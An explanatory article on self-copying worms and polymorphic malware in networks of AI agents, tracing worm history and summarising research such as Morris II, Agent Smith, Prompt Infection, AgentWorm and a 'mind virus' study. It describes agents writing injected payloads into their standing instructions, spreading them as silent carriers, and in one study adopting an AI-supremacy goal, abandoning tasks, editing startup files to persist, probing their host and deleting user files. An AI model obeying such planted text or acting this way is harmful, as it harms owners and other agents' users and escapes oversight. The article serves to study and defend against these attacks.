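# Worms and polymorphic malware in networks of cooperating AI agents

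## What are worms, polymorphic malware and networks of cooperating agents?

A computer worm is malware that copies itself from one host to another without a person's help. For most of the history of computing, the host was a machine and the worm was a program. People now give language models tasks such as reading mail, editing files, installing software and writing to other models. As a result, the host can also be an agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions, uses tools and keeps files between sessions, and the worm can be a paragraph of English. Agents that exchange messages or share files, tools or machines form an agent network, and a worm can spread through it along the same routes as the agents' ordinary work. Polymorphic malware changes form from copy to copy while keeping the same function. It predates these agents by decades, but it is relevant to them because language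 models are good at rewording text without changing its meaning.

### Worms and viruses

Computer scientists were already debating the difference between worms and viruses in the 1980s. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a worm as a program that can run by itself and send a complete working copy of itself to other machines. It defines a virus as a fragment of code that adds itself to another program and runs only when that program runs. Spafford traced the word "worm" to the tapeworm, by way of John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory then borrowed it for programs that moved between machines doing useful work, so the word did not at first imply harm.

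Another test is whether a program needs a person to spread it. In GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), auditors working for the US Congress wrote that a worm spreads on its own, while a virus needs somebody to pass it along, usually unknowingly. They considered the difference subtle and called the 1988 worm a virus because the public did. The two tests mostly gave the same answer for programs of that era, but they give different answers for a self-copying text, which cannot run by itself but can spread with no person involved.

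A worm's payload is everything it carries, both the instruction to copy itself and any harmful action, such as deleting files, though many security writers use the word only for the harmful part. A hop is one transmission from an infected host to a new one.

The first worm, Creeper, was a harmless demonstration rather than malware. Bob Thomas, a programmer at the research firm BBN, wrote it in 1971 to demonstrate a system that let a running program move to another computer, one with spare capacity or the data the program needed. Kopriva (2021) points out in *50 years of malware?* that the original moved between machines without leaving a copy behind. A colleague, Ray Tomlinson, wrote the version that replicated. In OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014), Tomlinson recalled that the machines' operators had given permission, that Creeper could have visited at most 28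 machines, and that it caused no problems on any of them. He did see that a faulty copy could fail to register where it had already been and replicate for ever, and he wrote a second program, Reaper, to find and terminate the copies.

The Morris worm did real damage, though less than its reputation suggests. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that entered Unix machines through flaws in two common network programs, guessed passwords, and "trusted host" settings, which let a user of one computer log in to another without a password. GAO noted that these settings were a convenience rather than a flaw. They let the worm spread quickly through a local network once it had infected one machine. The worm destroyed no files, but it kept copying itself onto machines it had already infected until some of them could do no other work. Lawrence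 Livermore National Laboratory's *The 1988 Morris worm, the internet's first cyberattack* describes the program as an experiment that replicated faster than Morris had expected. Histories usually say it infected 6,000 of the internet's 60,000 computers. That figure reportedly came from scaling up an estimate for MIT alone, and GAO also cited a Harvard researcher who queried users across the network and put the number at 1,000 to 3,000. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) reports that most computers were clean again within two or three days.

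The WannaCry attack of 12 May 2017 shows why it helps to distinguish how malware spreads from the harm it does. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) called WannaCry ransomware, a term for its payload, which locked computers and demanded money. It was also a worm, because it spread from one vulnerable Windows machine to the next without anyone opening anything. *Investigation* reported that it reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, while the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017) put the number of countries at over 150 and blamed the North Korean government. In England, it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts. Every health service organisation it infected was running Windows without the necessary update, or in a version too old to receive one, although the service's own technology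 body had sent out alerts in March and April. WannaCry stopped locking devices that evening, after a security researcher activated a kill switch in it.

### Polymorphic code

Polymorphic code changes its form each time it copies itself but still does the same thing. It can do this because many different sequences of instructions have the same effect. For example, a program can double a number by adding it to itself or by multiplying it by two.

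An encrypted worm consists of a scrambled body and a short routine that unscrambles it. Using a new key for each copy makes the body look different, but the routine stays the same, so encryption alone does not make the worm polymorphic. Polymorphic code also rewrites the routine, which leaves scanners without an easy signature, the fixed pattern they use to recognise known malware.

The idea that a copy might differ from its parent is as old as the formal study of viruses. Fred Cohen's definition from the 1980s, which Spafford quotes, allowed for a copy that had "evolved", and NIST's *virus*, the US standards agency's glossary entry, still allows for a changed one. The idea appeared even earlier in fiction. In a set of stories by David Gerrold, as Spafford summarises them, a scientist writes a program named VIRUS and plans to sell a cure named VACCINE, but the cure stops working when noise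 on a telephone line alters VIRUS in transit. Text can also change unintentionally as it passes through several agents that each rephrase it a little. This is called drift, whereas a polymorphic worm is designed to change.

### What an agent is made of

At the centre of an agent is a language model: a very large set of numbers, its weights, together with the arithmetic that uses them to continue a stretch of text. A model alone can only produce more text. The program around it makes it an agent, by means of a loop:

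1. The program gathers the instructions, the request and any relevant files into one long text and hands this to the model.
2. The model's output is either an answer or a request to use a tool.
3. If it is a request, the program carries it out, adds the result to the long text and hands the whole thing back to the model.

The loop runs until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit on time or cost.

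Tools are ordinary software functions, such as searching the web, opening a file, running a command or sending an email. They determine what an agent can affect. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can do little damage whatever text it reads, while one that can send email and run commands can do about as much damage as an employee at an unlocked computer.

A model's weights do not normally change while it is in use, so an agent without files would remember nothing from earlier sessions. Standing instructions are files that the agent loads at the start of every session and treats as authoritative. They cover whom it works for, which rules apply and which tools to prefer. Memory files hold the agent's own notes, for instance that a certain customer likes to be phoned or that a certain test always fails on Mondays. In some systems the agent can edit both kinds of file. This is useful, but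 it also means that an infection in either kind can survive the end of the session or a restart of the machine, which security researchers call persistence.

The remaining part is the message channel, which can be an inbox, a chat room or a direct link through which the agent exchanges requests with people and other agents. Incoming messages go into the same long text as everything else.

### Prompt injection

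An agent's instructions and the material it reads end up in one text, so the agent can mistake the material for instructions. Prompt injection is text in that material that the agent treats as an instruction. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to summarise forty reviews of a hotel. As a joke, one reviewer has added a sentence asking any AI that reads the page to finish with a fact about penguins. The agent returns an accurate, useful summary, but ends it by saying that emperor penguins can dive below 500 metres. The traveller never asked for this, and the reviewer had no authority to instruct the agent. Nobody broke into anything, and the hotel's site and the agent's web browser both worked as intended.

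Conventional software mostly keeps commands apart from data, so a program that prints address labels does not treat an address as a command. A language model receives both as one stream of words and has to infer from wording and position which of them are instructions. Developers train models to give standing instructions and users' requests more weight than text from a web page, and many models would ignore the penguin sentence most of the time. But a model that mistakes that sentence for an instruction can make the same mistake with one that tells it to forward a file.

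An injection becomes a worm only if the injected text also gets each agent to pass it on. The joke in the hotel review is not a worm because it affects only the summaries that agents make of that page.

### What agents share

Agents in a network hold a good deal in common, for much the same reasons that people in an office do. Take a software company with one agent that answers customers' mail, another that writes code and another that tests it. They might share any of the following:

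- Message channels carry requests and results. The mail agent uses one to tell the coding agent about a bug.
- A retrieval store is a searchable collection of documents from which an agent pulls the passages that bear on its current task, because the whole collection would be too long for the model to take in at once. The company's manuals and old correspondence would sit in one.
- Workspaces are folders, code repositories or documents that several agents can read and edit, so that the tester can work on the coder's files without waiting for somebody to send them.
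- Skill marketplaces distribute skills, which are packages of instructions or code that add an ability to an agent, such as filling in a particular tax form. They save every owner from building the same thing again, and many are open to the public.
- Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let an agent act on an account, for example to send mail from the company's address or publish a new release. Sharing them spares a person from approving every login.
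- Computing power includes the graphics processors that run models. These are expensive and often stand idle, so owners pool them.

Channels, stores, workspaces and marketplaces all carry content from one party to another, but with very different delays. A message may arrive in a second, while a document can sit in a retrieval store for months until a query retrieves it. Credentials and computing power determine how much an infected agent can do, and on whose machines. None of these is a defect, and neither were the trusted-host settings that the Morris worm exploited in 1988.

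### Text, code and models

A worm in a network of cooperating agents can be text, a program or a whole model, and the requirements for the new host differ greatly among the three.

Text that agents obey is by far the lightest kind. It can fit in an email, and the host supplies everything else: the model that reads it, the tools that carry it out and the channel that sends it on. It is also easy to vary, since any agent can reword it. Self-copying text is closer to a virus by Spafford's test, because it does nothing until a program on the host processes it, but it is a worm by GAO's test, because it can spread without anyone taking part. People who use the word "worm" for agents mean it in GAO's sense.

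Worms have traditionally been program code, as the Morris worm and WannaCry were. Code needs a way into a machine that can run it. The Morris worm could infect only two families of computer, both running Berkeley's version of Unix, so much of the network was safe from it. Agent networks give code new ways to spread, such as a skill that an agent installs on its own initiative. A program can also use a language model to choose its next step on each machine.

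The largest type of worm is a model that copies its own weights to each new host. Because each copy includes the model that makes its decisions, it doesn't need an agent already on the host or an AI company's servers. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, occupies 140 gigabytes. Sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about three hours, and the host needs processors with enough memory to run it at a useful speed. Smaller models fit on a laptop but are less capable.

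An attack can combine these. A text might lead an agent to install a program, which might then fetch a small model. Distinguishing them still helps a defender, who would look for the text in what agents read, the program in what machines run, and signs of the model in very large file transfers and heavy processor use.

For all of them, the reproduction number R is the average number of new infections one infected host causes when all other hosts are uninfected. If ten infected agents in a large, otherwise uninfected network infect twenty more in total, R is 2.

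## How does an instruction copy itself from one agent to the next?

An instruction spreads through an agent network when the agents that receive it do four things:

1. They read text from a source that their owners do not control, such as an email, a web page or another agent's message.
2. They treat part of that text as an instruction.
3. They store it where they, or other agents, will read it again.
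4. They send it on.

Suppose a stranger emails a company on Monday with a message that contains a self-copying passage. The company's mail agent files the message in a retrieval store. On Thursday, a customer asks about an invoice. The store returns the stranger's message along with real correspondence about invoices, and the model follows the passage and puts a copy of it at the bottom of the reply. When the customer's own mail agent files that reply, the passage has spread from one agent to another.

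The copying could have stopped at any of four points. An agent that read only its colleagues' mail would never have received the passage. A model that treated the passage as ordinary text would have only answered the question about the invoice. If the agent had deleted the message on Monday, it would have had nothing to retrieve on Thursday. An agent that could not send mail would have stayed infected without infecting any others.

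A defender can stop an infection by making these steps less likely to succeed, even if none becomes impossible. Suppose the passage comes within reach of 20 agents, and half of the remaining agents comply at each of four steps. Then 20 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1.25 of them pass it on, so R is above 1 and the infection grows. If only a third comply at one of the steps, R falls to about 0.83 and the infection dies out. Real models often refuse injected instructions. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that prompt injections through 14 different routes into a six-agent system succeeded 31.2% of the time before the researchers added any defences.

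Storage is the hardest condition to remove, because a network has many places to keep text. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, switched off the permissions of one agent program. An agent that couldn't send messages stayed infected but passed nothing on. An agent that couldn't write files kept no lasting infection but still passed the payload on, because each message it sent was a stored copy for the next agent to read. Switching off both permissions prevented lasting infection and spread, but it also stopped the agent from doing its normal work.

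### Morris II

In March 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi described a self-copying email in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. They named it Morris II, after the 1988 worm. It targeted an email assistant that saves incoming messages in a retrieval store and pulls out related ones when its owner asks for a draft. They considered an application at risk if it takes input from outsiders, adds new data to its store automatically, exchanges messages with other copies of itself, and uses the store to write those messages. They thought Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini for Workspace already met these conditions, though they attacked neither product.

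They defined the payload by its effect on the model. If G is the model and w is the payload, then

G(a ‖ w ‖ b) → a′ ‖ w ‖ p ‖ b′

Here ‖ joins pieces of text, a and b stand for harmless text before and after the payload, and p is the result of the harmful action, such as a list of private phone numbers. Because w appears on both sides of the arrow, another model that receives the output should produce w again, and so should each model after it.

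The test used 2,000 emails sent or received by 20 employees of the energy company Enron. Each employee had a store of 100 emails, to which one infected email was added. An assistant running Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then wrote 3,000 emails, split equally among new messages based on a subject line, expansions of a short draft, and replies. The attack succeeded if the assistant retrieved the infected email, copied its payload word for word, and disclosed at least one piece of private information. When the assistant drew on 20 stored emails at a time, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time for replies and expansions. The rate was lower for new messages because their subject lines had little in common with the infected email.

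That 20% depends heavily on the size of the store. Each employee had 100 emails, so retrieving 20 at random would have included any given email about as often. In a mailbox of 50,000 messages, the infected email would compete with far more messages for retrieval. Its retrieval rate also varied with the harmless text around the payload, from 19.5% to 77.1% in one comparison.

Assistants that retrieved the payload usually copied it intact. Cohen and colleagues ran 50 chains of 20 employees, feeding each employee's assistant the previous one's output. More than 90% of the copies were complete and working up to the eleventh hop. By the twentieth, between 40% and 80% were, depending on how many other emails the model had to read.

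Cohen and colleagues called Morris II a "zero-click" worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the term means only that nobody has to click on anything in the infected email. The assistant must still file the message automatically, retrieve it later and pass it to the model. In the scenario that Cohen and colleagues described, a person also sends the finished draft, with the stolen information in plain view. Morris II therefore spreads without a person's help only where assistants send mail that nobody reads first. The stolen information goes to the email's recipient rather than to the attacker.

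The researchers did all of this in a laboratory, on an email application they wrote themselves. They later renamed the worm RAGworm, after retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for drawing on a store in this way. Cohen (2025) reported in *Here Comes the AI Worm* that each infected assistant compromised 20 new ones within one to three days, which would put R at 20 or more in that simulated network.

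### Agent Smith and Prompt Infection

Agents can spread an infection by copying images as well as text. A month before Morris II, *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) infected simulated agents with a picture. The agents ran LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts both images and text, and each had an album of ten pictures. In every round, the agents paired off at random. One agent in each pair chose a picture from its album and asked a question about it, and its partner answered and added the picture to its own album.

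The researchers made barely noticeable changes to the pixels or border of one picture until it had two effects. An agent with the picture in its album would nearly always choose it, whatever the conversation was about, and both it and the agent it was talking to would then produce a harmful sentence chosen in advance. Since choosing a picture also meant sending it, the infection needed no separate instruction to copy itself. It started with one agent out of 256, and by the 24th round about 98% of them were producing the harmful sentence.

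In the best-known result, the picture reached almost all of a million agents in 27 to 31 rounds. Gu and colleagues describe the infection as starting with a single agent, but to save computing time they put the picture into 1,024 albums at the outset. By their formula, starting from one agent would have taken about 14 more rounds even with perfect transmission. The spread would still be very fast, because the number of infected agents can grow by half in each round.

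When an agent's album was full, the oldest picture dropped out, so the agent could lose the infection. Smaller albums slowed the spread but did not stop it. In round 16, roughly half the agents were producing the harmful sentence when albums held two pictures, compared with 78% to 90% when they held ten.

To use this attack, an attacker would need to know which models the agents were running, because the researchers computed the picture for particular models. When they tried ordinary prompt injection instead, both as text and as words inside a picture, it infected no agents.

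Text did work later that year, on stronger models. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) built teams of agents that worked in sequence. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and the others planned, summarised, edited and wrote. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lee and Tiwari paired 120 user requests with three kinds of attack (scams, manipulated content and links to malware) and tested the theft of personal data separately. For comparison, they used an injection that the first agent would repeat once but that had no instruction to keep copying it.

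Self-copying mattered most when agents could see little of each other's work. When every agent received the whole message history, the self-copying version was about 14% more successful than the simple one with GPT-4o, and roughly three times as successful with GPT-3.5. It did slightly worse at data theft in larger teams, because three agents had to cooperate to steal the data and copying the payload gave each of them one more task to get wrong. When each agent saw only part of the history, all attacks became harder, because any agent that failed to pass the payload on would stop the spread. The simple version then rarely got past the second agent, while the self-copying one could continue.

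The attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o, the more capable model, than against GPT-3.5. When an attack on GPT-4o failed, it was usually because the model ignored the injected text. GPT-3.5 seldom ignored the text, but it often garbled the payload or did nothing useful with it. A worm depends on its hosts following instructions accurately, which more capable models do better.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated small towns in which agents chatted in random pairs, starting with one infected resident. The infection reached everyone after an average of 4.7 turns in a town of 10 and 6.3 turns in a town of 20. The payload could keep spreading only if agents recalled it from memory. Before each conversation, an agent recalled three memories, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. One version of the payload made the model give it the highest rating, and it spread to the whole town.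 Without that manipulation, GPT-4o rated the payload 1.94 out of 10, the agents stopped recalling it, and the infection died out after three turns.

These experiments used agents the researchers had built themselves. AgentHopper, which *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes in a survey of prompt-injection attacks, extended the idea to AI coding assistants. It used git repositories, the shared archives where programmers keep their code and its history, to store the payload and pass it on. Saving the payload in a shared archive meets both the third and fourth conditions, since anything one agent saves there is available to the next.

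### AgentWorm

In March 2026, Zhang, Wei and colleagues released an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. They first called the attack ClawWorm and describe it in *AgentWorm* (2026). OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active copies by that April. It can run commands, browse the web, edit files, install skills from a public marketplace, and talk to people and other agents on more than 50 messaging services.

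AgentWorm gets an agent to write the payload into its own standing instructions. OpenClaw loads these without checking who wrote them, so this one change does most of the worm's work. From then on the agent carries out the harmful action each time it starts, and it sends the payload to other agents it meets, as if its owner had told it to. The researchers tested three routes from an infected agent to a new one:

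- Web page: the infected agent shares a link to a page that the attacker controls, and the new agent copies the payload from there.
- Skill: the infected agent recommends a malicious skill from the marketplace, and the skill's setup steps put the payload in place.
- Direct message: the infected agent sends the payload itself, so its model has to write the text out again at every hop.

The experiment combined each route with three harmful actions. One collected information about the host machine, another wasted its computing power, and the third fetched new instructions from an address the attacker controlled, so the attacker could later change the worm's behaviour without infecting the agents again. Each combination was run 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. OpenClaw ran unmodified on its default settings.

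The researchers tested three phases in each trial. For persistence, they checked whether the payload was in the agent's standing instructions. For execution, they restarted the agent and looked for a file that only the harmful action would have created. For propagation, they gave the agent a harmless everyday request in a new channel and checked whether its response included the payload. A trial counted as a success only if all three phases worked, and 63% of trials succeeded.

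| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All five models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skills were the most effective attack route for every model except MiniMax-M2.5. The clearest case is GLM-5, which resisted most attacks through web pages and direct messages but gave in to 90% of those through skills. A likely reason is that agents expect skills to include setup steps they should follow, whereas a stranger's request in a chat is easier to recognise as suspicious. However, the researchers had installed the skill packages in advance, so the 82% figure is better evidence of what agents do with a malicious skill than of how often they would choose to install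 one.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the worm's success varied with the harmful action it carried out. Across all models and routes, 69% of the attacks that collected information succeeded, compared with 57% of those that fetched new instructions. The gap was much wider in some cases, such as when the payload reached GLM-5 by direct message, where the rates were 62% and 16%. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that success depends entirely on the route.

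When an infected agent could try up to three times, its success rate against Kimi-K2.5 rose from 22% on the first attempt to 40% by the last, and against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%. The paper concludes that repeated attempts wear down a model's defences, but repetition alone is enough to explain the increase. Three independent attempts at 22% each would succeed at least once about 53% of the time, which is more than the 40% observed, so there is no sign that later attempts worked better than the first. Defenders face much the same problem either way, because a model that refuses most of the time will still comply eventually if other agents keep asking.

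The infection also survived restarts. In a separate set of 90 trials, the researchers restarted each infected agent five times, and the payload was still in the standing instructions every time.

### Silent carriers

An agent can refuse to carry out the harmful action and still spread the worm. Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant of the five models, wrote the payload into its standing instructions in 65% of trials. It often refused to run the command after the restart, so it carried out the harmful action in only 48% of trials, but it sent the payload on in 55%.

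The payload contains separate instructions for running a command and for messaging other agents. Models and security tools are built to flag unfamiliar commands, but sending a message is an everyday part of the agent's job, and here its own standing instructions call for it. An agent can therefore refuse the command and still spread the payload. Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers". Their owners would have little reason to suspect anything, since nothing bad happens on their machines.

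The 63% figure is too low as a measure of spread because it excludes trials in which the agent passed the payload on but did not complete the other phases. Averaged over the five models, agents sent the payload in about 73% of trials.

### Hermes Agent and the limits of the test

To test whether the problem was specific to OpenClaw, the researchers adapted AgentWorm to Hermes Agent, a program made by Nous Research. Hermes has two protections that OpenClaw lacked. A scanner checks each skill against more than 65 rules before installation, and the program loads only a short description of each skill at startup and the rest when the agent needs it. The scanner blocked the original harmful actions every time, but the versions that the researchers then rewrote passed.

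The adapted worm succeeded in 57% of trials on Hermes. This figure is not comparable with the 63% on OpenClaw, because the Hermes test used only MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five models, and only a version of the skill route. The same model and route gave 91% on OpenClaw, so Hermes's protections, or the changes needed to get around them, lowered the success rate. The test was also small, with 20 trials for each of the three harmful actions, and its result is consistent with a true rate of about 44% to 69%. It still shows that the method can work on a program with different code. Silent carriers appeared here too, with the payload spreading in 78% of trials and the harmful action running in 67%.

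Both tests took place on an isolated network. The OpenClaw agents all ran on one machine and talked through a simulated message channel with little other traffic. Real channels are busier, and a payload may have less effect on a model that has a hundred other messages to read. No human was watching the experiments, whereas people in a real channel might question why one agent is asking another to change its standing instructions. The researchers infected the first agent themselves, so the trials do not show how hard it would be to start an outbreak. Zhang and colleagues expect a real worm to spread more slowly than theirs, and their projection for a network of 40,000 agents is based on these laboratory rates.

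The propagation measure records only whether an infected agent sends the payload, not whether the next agent becomes infected. In separate tests of onward infection, the worm continued for up to five hops, the most the researchers tried.

### Which files carry an infection

AgentWorm's designers had to know which of OpenClaw's files to target. Zha and Wang automated that step in a study published in May 2026. Their tool reads an agent program's source code and traces which files the model will read. They ran it on three open-source agent programs, which they left unnamed while the maintainers worked on fixes, and found 31 files that an agent could write to and that its model would later read.

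The contents of five of these files went into the system prompt, the part of the model's input that holds background such as the agent's identity and rules. The contents of the other 26 went into the user prompt, which holds the current request. Agents obeyed instructions from those 26 files more often. Zha and Wang suggest that this is because developers train models to treat the user prompt as a direct request, and because models give extra weight to text near the end of their input.

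Scheduled task files were the most dangerous. Many agent programs keep a list of pending jobs and have the model read it at regular intervals, so the agent can work unprompted. The model reads a payload in that list at the next check, even if nobody has contacted the agent since it was added. If the agent then posts its results in a shared channel, other agents read the payload there and may add it to their own lists.

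It is hard to tell how much more dangerous these files are, because Zha and Wang rate obedience only as "High" for the user prompt and "Lower" for the system prompt, without numbers. A "Lower" rate can still be high enough for a worm, since AgentWorm spread through standing instructions, which OpenClaw places in the system prompt.

From a single message, the infection made three hops in each program without human involvement. It also made three hops along a chain of different programs without being adapted to each one, needing only a channel that the agents shared. In another test, an agent that could only edit files and send messages infected one that could run commands, and the second agent then carried out the attacker's instructions with its own, greater permissions. The two models compared in the study, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the attacker's instructions every time.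 Both are small models from before 2026, and the study does not give the number of trials, so this is weak evidence of how newer models would behave.

Zha and Wang argue that reading is a greater danger than writing for an agent, because a payload does nothing until it reaches the model. Their permissions test supports this, since the worm still spread when the agent could not write files at all. Engineers normally protect a system's integrity by controlling who can write to its files, and treat reading mainly as a privacy matter. When an agent can write files, it may save a payload and read it back weeks later, and a filter that checks one conversation at a time would have no basis for connecting the two events.

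## Can a goal spread between agents by persuasion alone?

Most of the worms described so far rely on an agent mistaking text for an instruction it has to follow. An agent might also pass something on because another agent persuaded it to. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested this with agents that could ignore, question or refuse whatever other agents sent them. Goals did spread this way, but they usually changed as they spread unless the payload also included a request for exact copying. Openly harmful goals spread on fewer models than harmless ones.

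### How persuasion differs from injection

The study defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads because each agent that adopts it acts in ways that lead other agents to adopt it. The virus may also change the agent's other behaviour, much as a worm's payload can include a harmful action.

That definition is broad enough to cover Morris II, but the mind-virus experiments tested a narrower case. In the Morris II tests, the email program filed and retrieved the payload automatically, and the model then repeated it. In the mind-virus experiments, the receiving agent knows that a message comes from another agent and can reply with questions or objections. The idea spreads only if the agent saves it and later raises it with someone else. "Persuaded" is shorthand for that behaviour, and the results don't depend on whether a language model can believe anything.

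In one conversation, an infected agent offered a newcomer instructions for keeping a cryptocurrency advertisement among its files. The newcomer was interested in agents handing down a tradition across memory wipes, but warned that it would withdraw if this involved deceiving anyone outside. The infected agent then sent the full text and admitted that it used pressure. The newcomer copied the text into its standing instructions anyway.

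Persuasion is still hard to distinguish from injection here, because these payloads also contain instructions for saving and sharing them. AgentWorm's direct-message route worked similarly. The researchers had a language model write and revise their payloads over several generations, and kept the versions that spread best.

### A team of six coding agents

The first experiment put six agents to work on a shared software project for 30 turns each. Five of them took tasks from a common queue, worked in the same folders and could send each other private messages. The sixth started with a payload in place of its normal instructions and could do nothing except send messages. In one layout it could message all five others, and in a second it could message only one agent, which could message the rest.

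At the end, each of the five agents got a warning that it was about to lose its memory and one last turn to save whatever mattered to it. A separate model then scored each agent's memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. For an idea about protecting whales, an agent scored 1 if it only retold what it had heard. To score 3, it had to take up the cause itself, for example by proposing a conservation project. An agent that passed the idea on without adopting it, as AgentWorm's silent carriers did, would have counted as uninfected.

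Two of the ideas, whale welfare and AI welfare, were mostly harmless. The harmful ones were the dominance of one country (China, America or Germany, in separate versions) and the supremacy of AI systems over people. AI welfare spread on every model in the comparison except DeepSeek V3.2, whose agents did not save it to memory, apparently because they lacked the skill. AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

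Claude Haiku 4.5's resistance to the harmful payloads is more informative than GPT-5.4's. Papadopoulos and colleagues developed the payloads on Gemini 3 Flash after every attempt to develop one on Haiku had failed. Haiku therefore resisted payloads aimed at it, while GPT-5.4 resisted only payloads designed for a different model.

Adopting an idea changed what the agents did. In one run, Haiku agents wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but couldn't because they had no email. Gemini agents with the AI supremacy payload abandoned their tasks, wrote programs to spread the message and edited startup files to make it persist. In 1 of 20 trials, they probed the cloud service that hosted them. The Gemini agents also often discussed converting or shutting out teammates who had not joined, even in conversations between two agents that had both started without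 the payload.

Few agents became infected in the layout where the idea needed two hops, partly because it had to pass through the seeded agent's single contact. That contact was also a much weaker advocate than the seeded agent, which had instructions devoted to the idea, no other work, and 30 turns to keep raising it. The contact had coding tasks to do and could only relay what it had picked up in conversation.

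For example, suppose the seeded agent persuades 60% of the agents it contacts, and those agents then persuade 20% of the agents they contact. Ignoring any further spread, the seeded agent would infect an average of three of its five teammates if it could reach them all. If it could reach only one, which could then reach the other four, the expected total would be 0.6 + (0.6 × 0.2 × 4), or about one. The payloads had also evolved in the fully connected layout, where they could score well without becoming good at spreading through agents they had already persuaded.

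Hearing an idea from several teammates may also have helped it spread. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told a model how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, and measured how likely the model was to agree. The first few endorsements had little effect, but then the probability of agreement rose steeply. For one plausible claim, it reached 50% with endorsements from three expert peers or about nine unreliable ones. In a well-connected team, each agent that accepts an idea adds to the number of endorsements the others hear. The test used two small models that gave one-word answers and saw no arguments, so the results are only suggestive about agents that debate with each other.

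### Chains of agents that meet in pairs

A goal can spread through a large agent network only if it persists without the original spreader. In the second experiment, each agent had its own sandbox, a memory file, and a file of standing instructions modelled on OpenClaw's. An infected agent talked with a clean one for ten turns each. The system then erased the conversation, so the newly infected agent had only its files when it met the next clean agent.

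The researchers ran a fixed number of meetings at each hop, divided among the agents infected at the previous hop. The share of clean agents that became infected estimates p, the chance of transmission in one meeting. An infection tends to grow if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, or more than two when p = 50%.

The payloads from the coding team did poorly in this setting. The AI supremacy and German dominance payloads failed to infect even the first target, possibly because OpenClaw's default standing instructions made agents more wary. Three others lasted ten hops, but the researchers found only weak traces of the original idea when they questioned the infected agents. A new search, run on two-hop chains, produced some payloads that kept their ideas mostly intact for ten hops. Many others looked equally good over two hops but later lost their content.

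### Drift and exact copying

The content usually became milder as it passed between agents. A payload about AI rights became a custom of treating the next agent as real and keeping a record of it, with no mention of rights. One about American dominance began with the claim that agents depend on American technology and ended as a remark about their dependence on Linux. An agent late in the AI supremacy chain was waiting for humans to set its goals and offered to write monitoring scripts in the meantime.

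Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons the idea changed as it spread. Agents often kept their standing instructions and blended the new idea with the old advice about being helpful. Each agent also retold the idea in its own words and tended to make it more acceptable to itself. Even small losses add up quickly over many retellings. If every agent kept 90% of the content, about 35% would remain after ten hops.

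The infection rate did not fall as the original idea faded. In this experiment, an agent stayed in the chain as long as its files contained something it was likely to pass on, whatever the subject. An attacker's message could therefore still spread well after it had stopped doing what the attacker wanted.

The evolutionary search got around this with text instructing each agent to copy it word for word. An exact copy gives the next agent the original wording instead of the previous agent's interpretation, so errors don't build up. Gemini 3 Flash often replaced its standing instructions with a long payload. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so less readily, so its payloads travelled in separate files. Exact copying makes a mind virus more like Morris II, since persuasion gets the text accepted but copying preserves it. It also removes the variation that helps a payload avoid detection.

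Copying worked especially well for payloads that asked for a specific action. The four tested payloads asked agents to save a cryptocurrency advertisement, secretly alter how a programming tool labelled files, delete a user's files, or run an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread on both Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash. Infection rates dropped slightly at the second hop, then stayed roughly constant. Agents did not always carry out the action exactly as asked. For example, some inspected the installation script before running it.

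Haiku never spread an openly harmful ideology in these experiments, but it did spread the instruction to delete files, which the payload presented as routine tidying. The finding that harmful content spreads less well therefore applies mainly to harm that the agent recognises. However, a disguised payload for stealing secrets failed on Haiku after several attempts, though it had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

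Changes in wording can also help a payload spread. When the researchers extended the chains to 20 hops, all four actions survived. Two payloads stayed close to their original wording, while the other two accumulated changes, and some of the altered versions infected more agents than the originals. Successful changes included crediting the text to a named agent and turning commands into suggestions. Between hops, the researchers deleted every file except the standing instructions so that the changes were easier to follow, which means real payloads might evolve differently.

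### Where the agent stores the idea

Most infected agents saved the action payloads in their standing instructions, and the others used ordinary files. The difference mattered a great deal at the next hop:

| Spreading agent | Infected the next agent | Spreader failed to pass it on | Next agent did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, seeded by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Payload in standing instructions (88% of later spreaders) | 55% | 23% | 22% |
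| Payload in an ordinary file (12%) | 17% | 68% | 14% |

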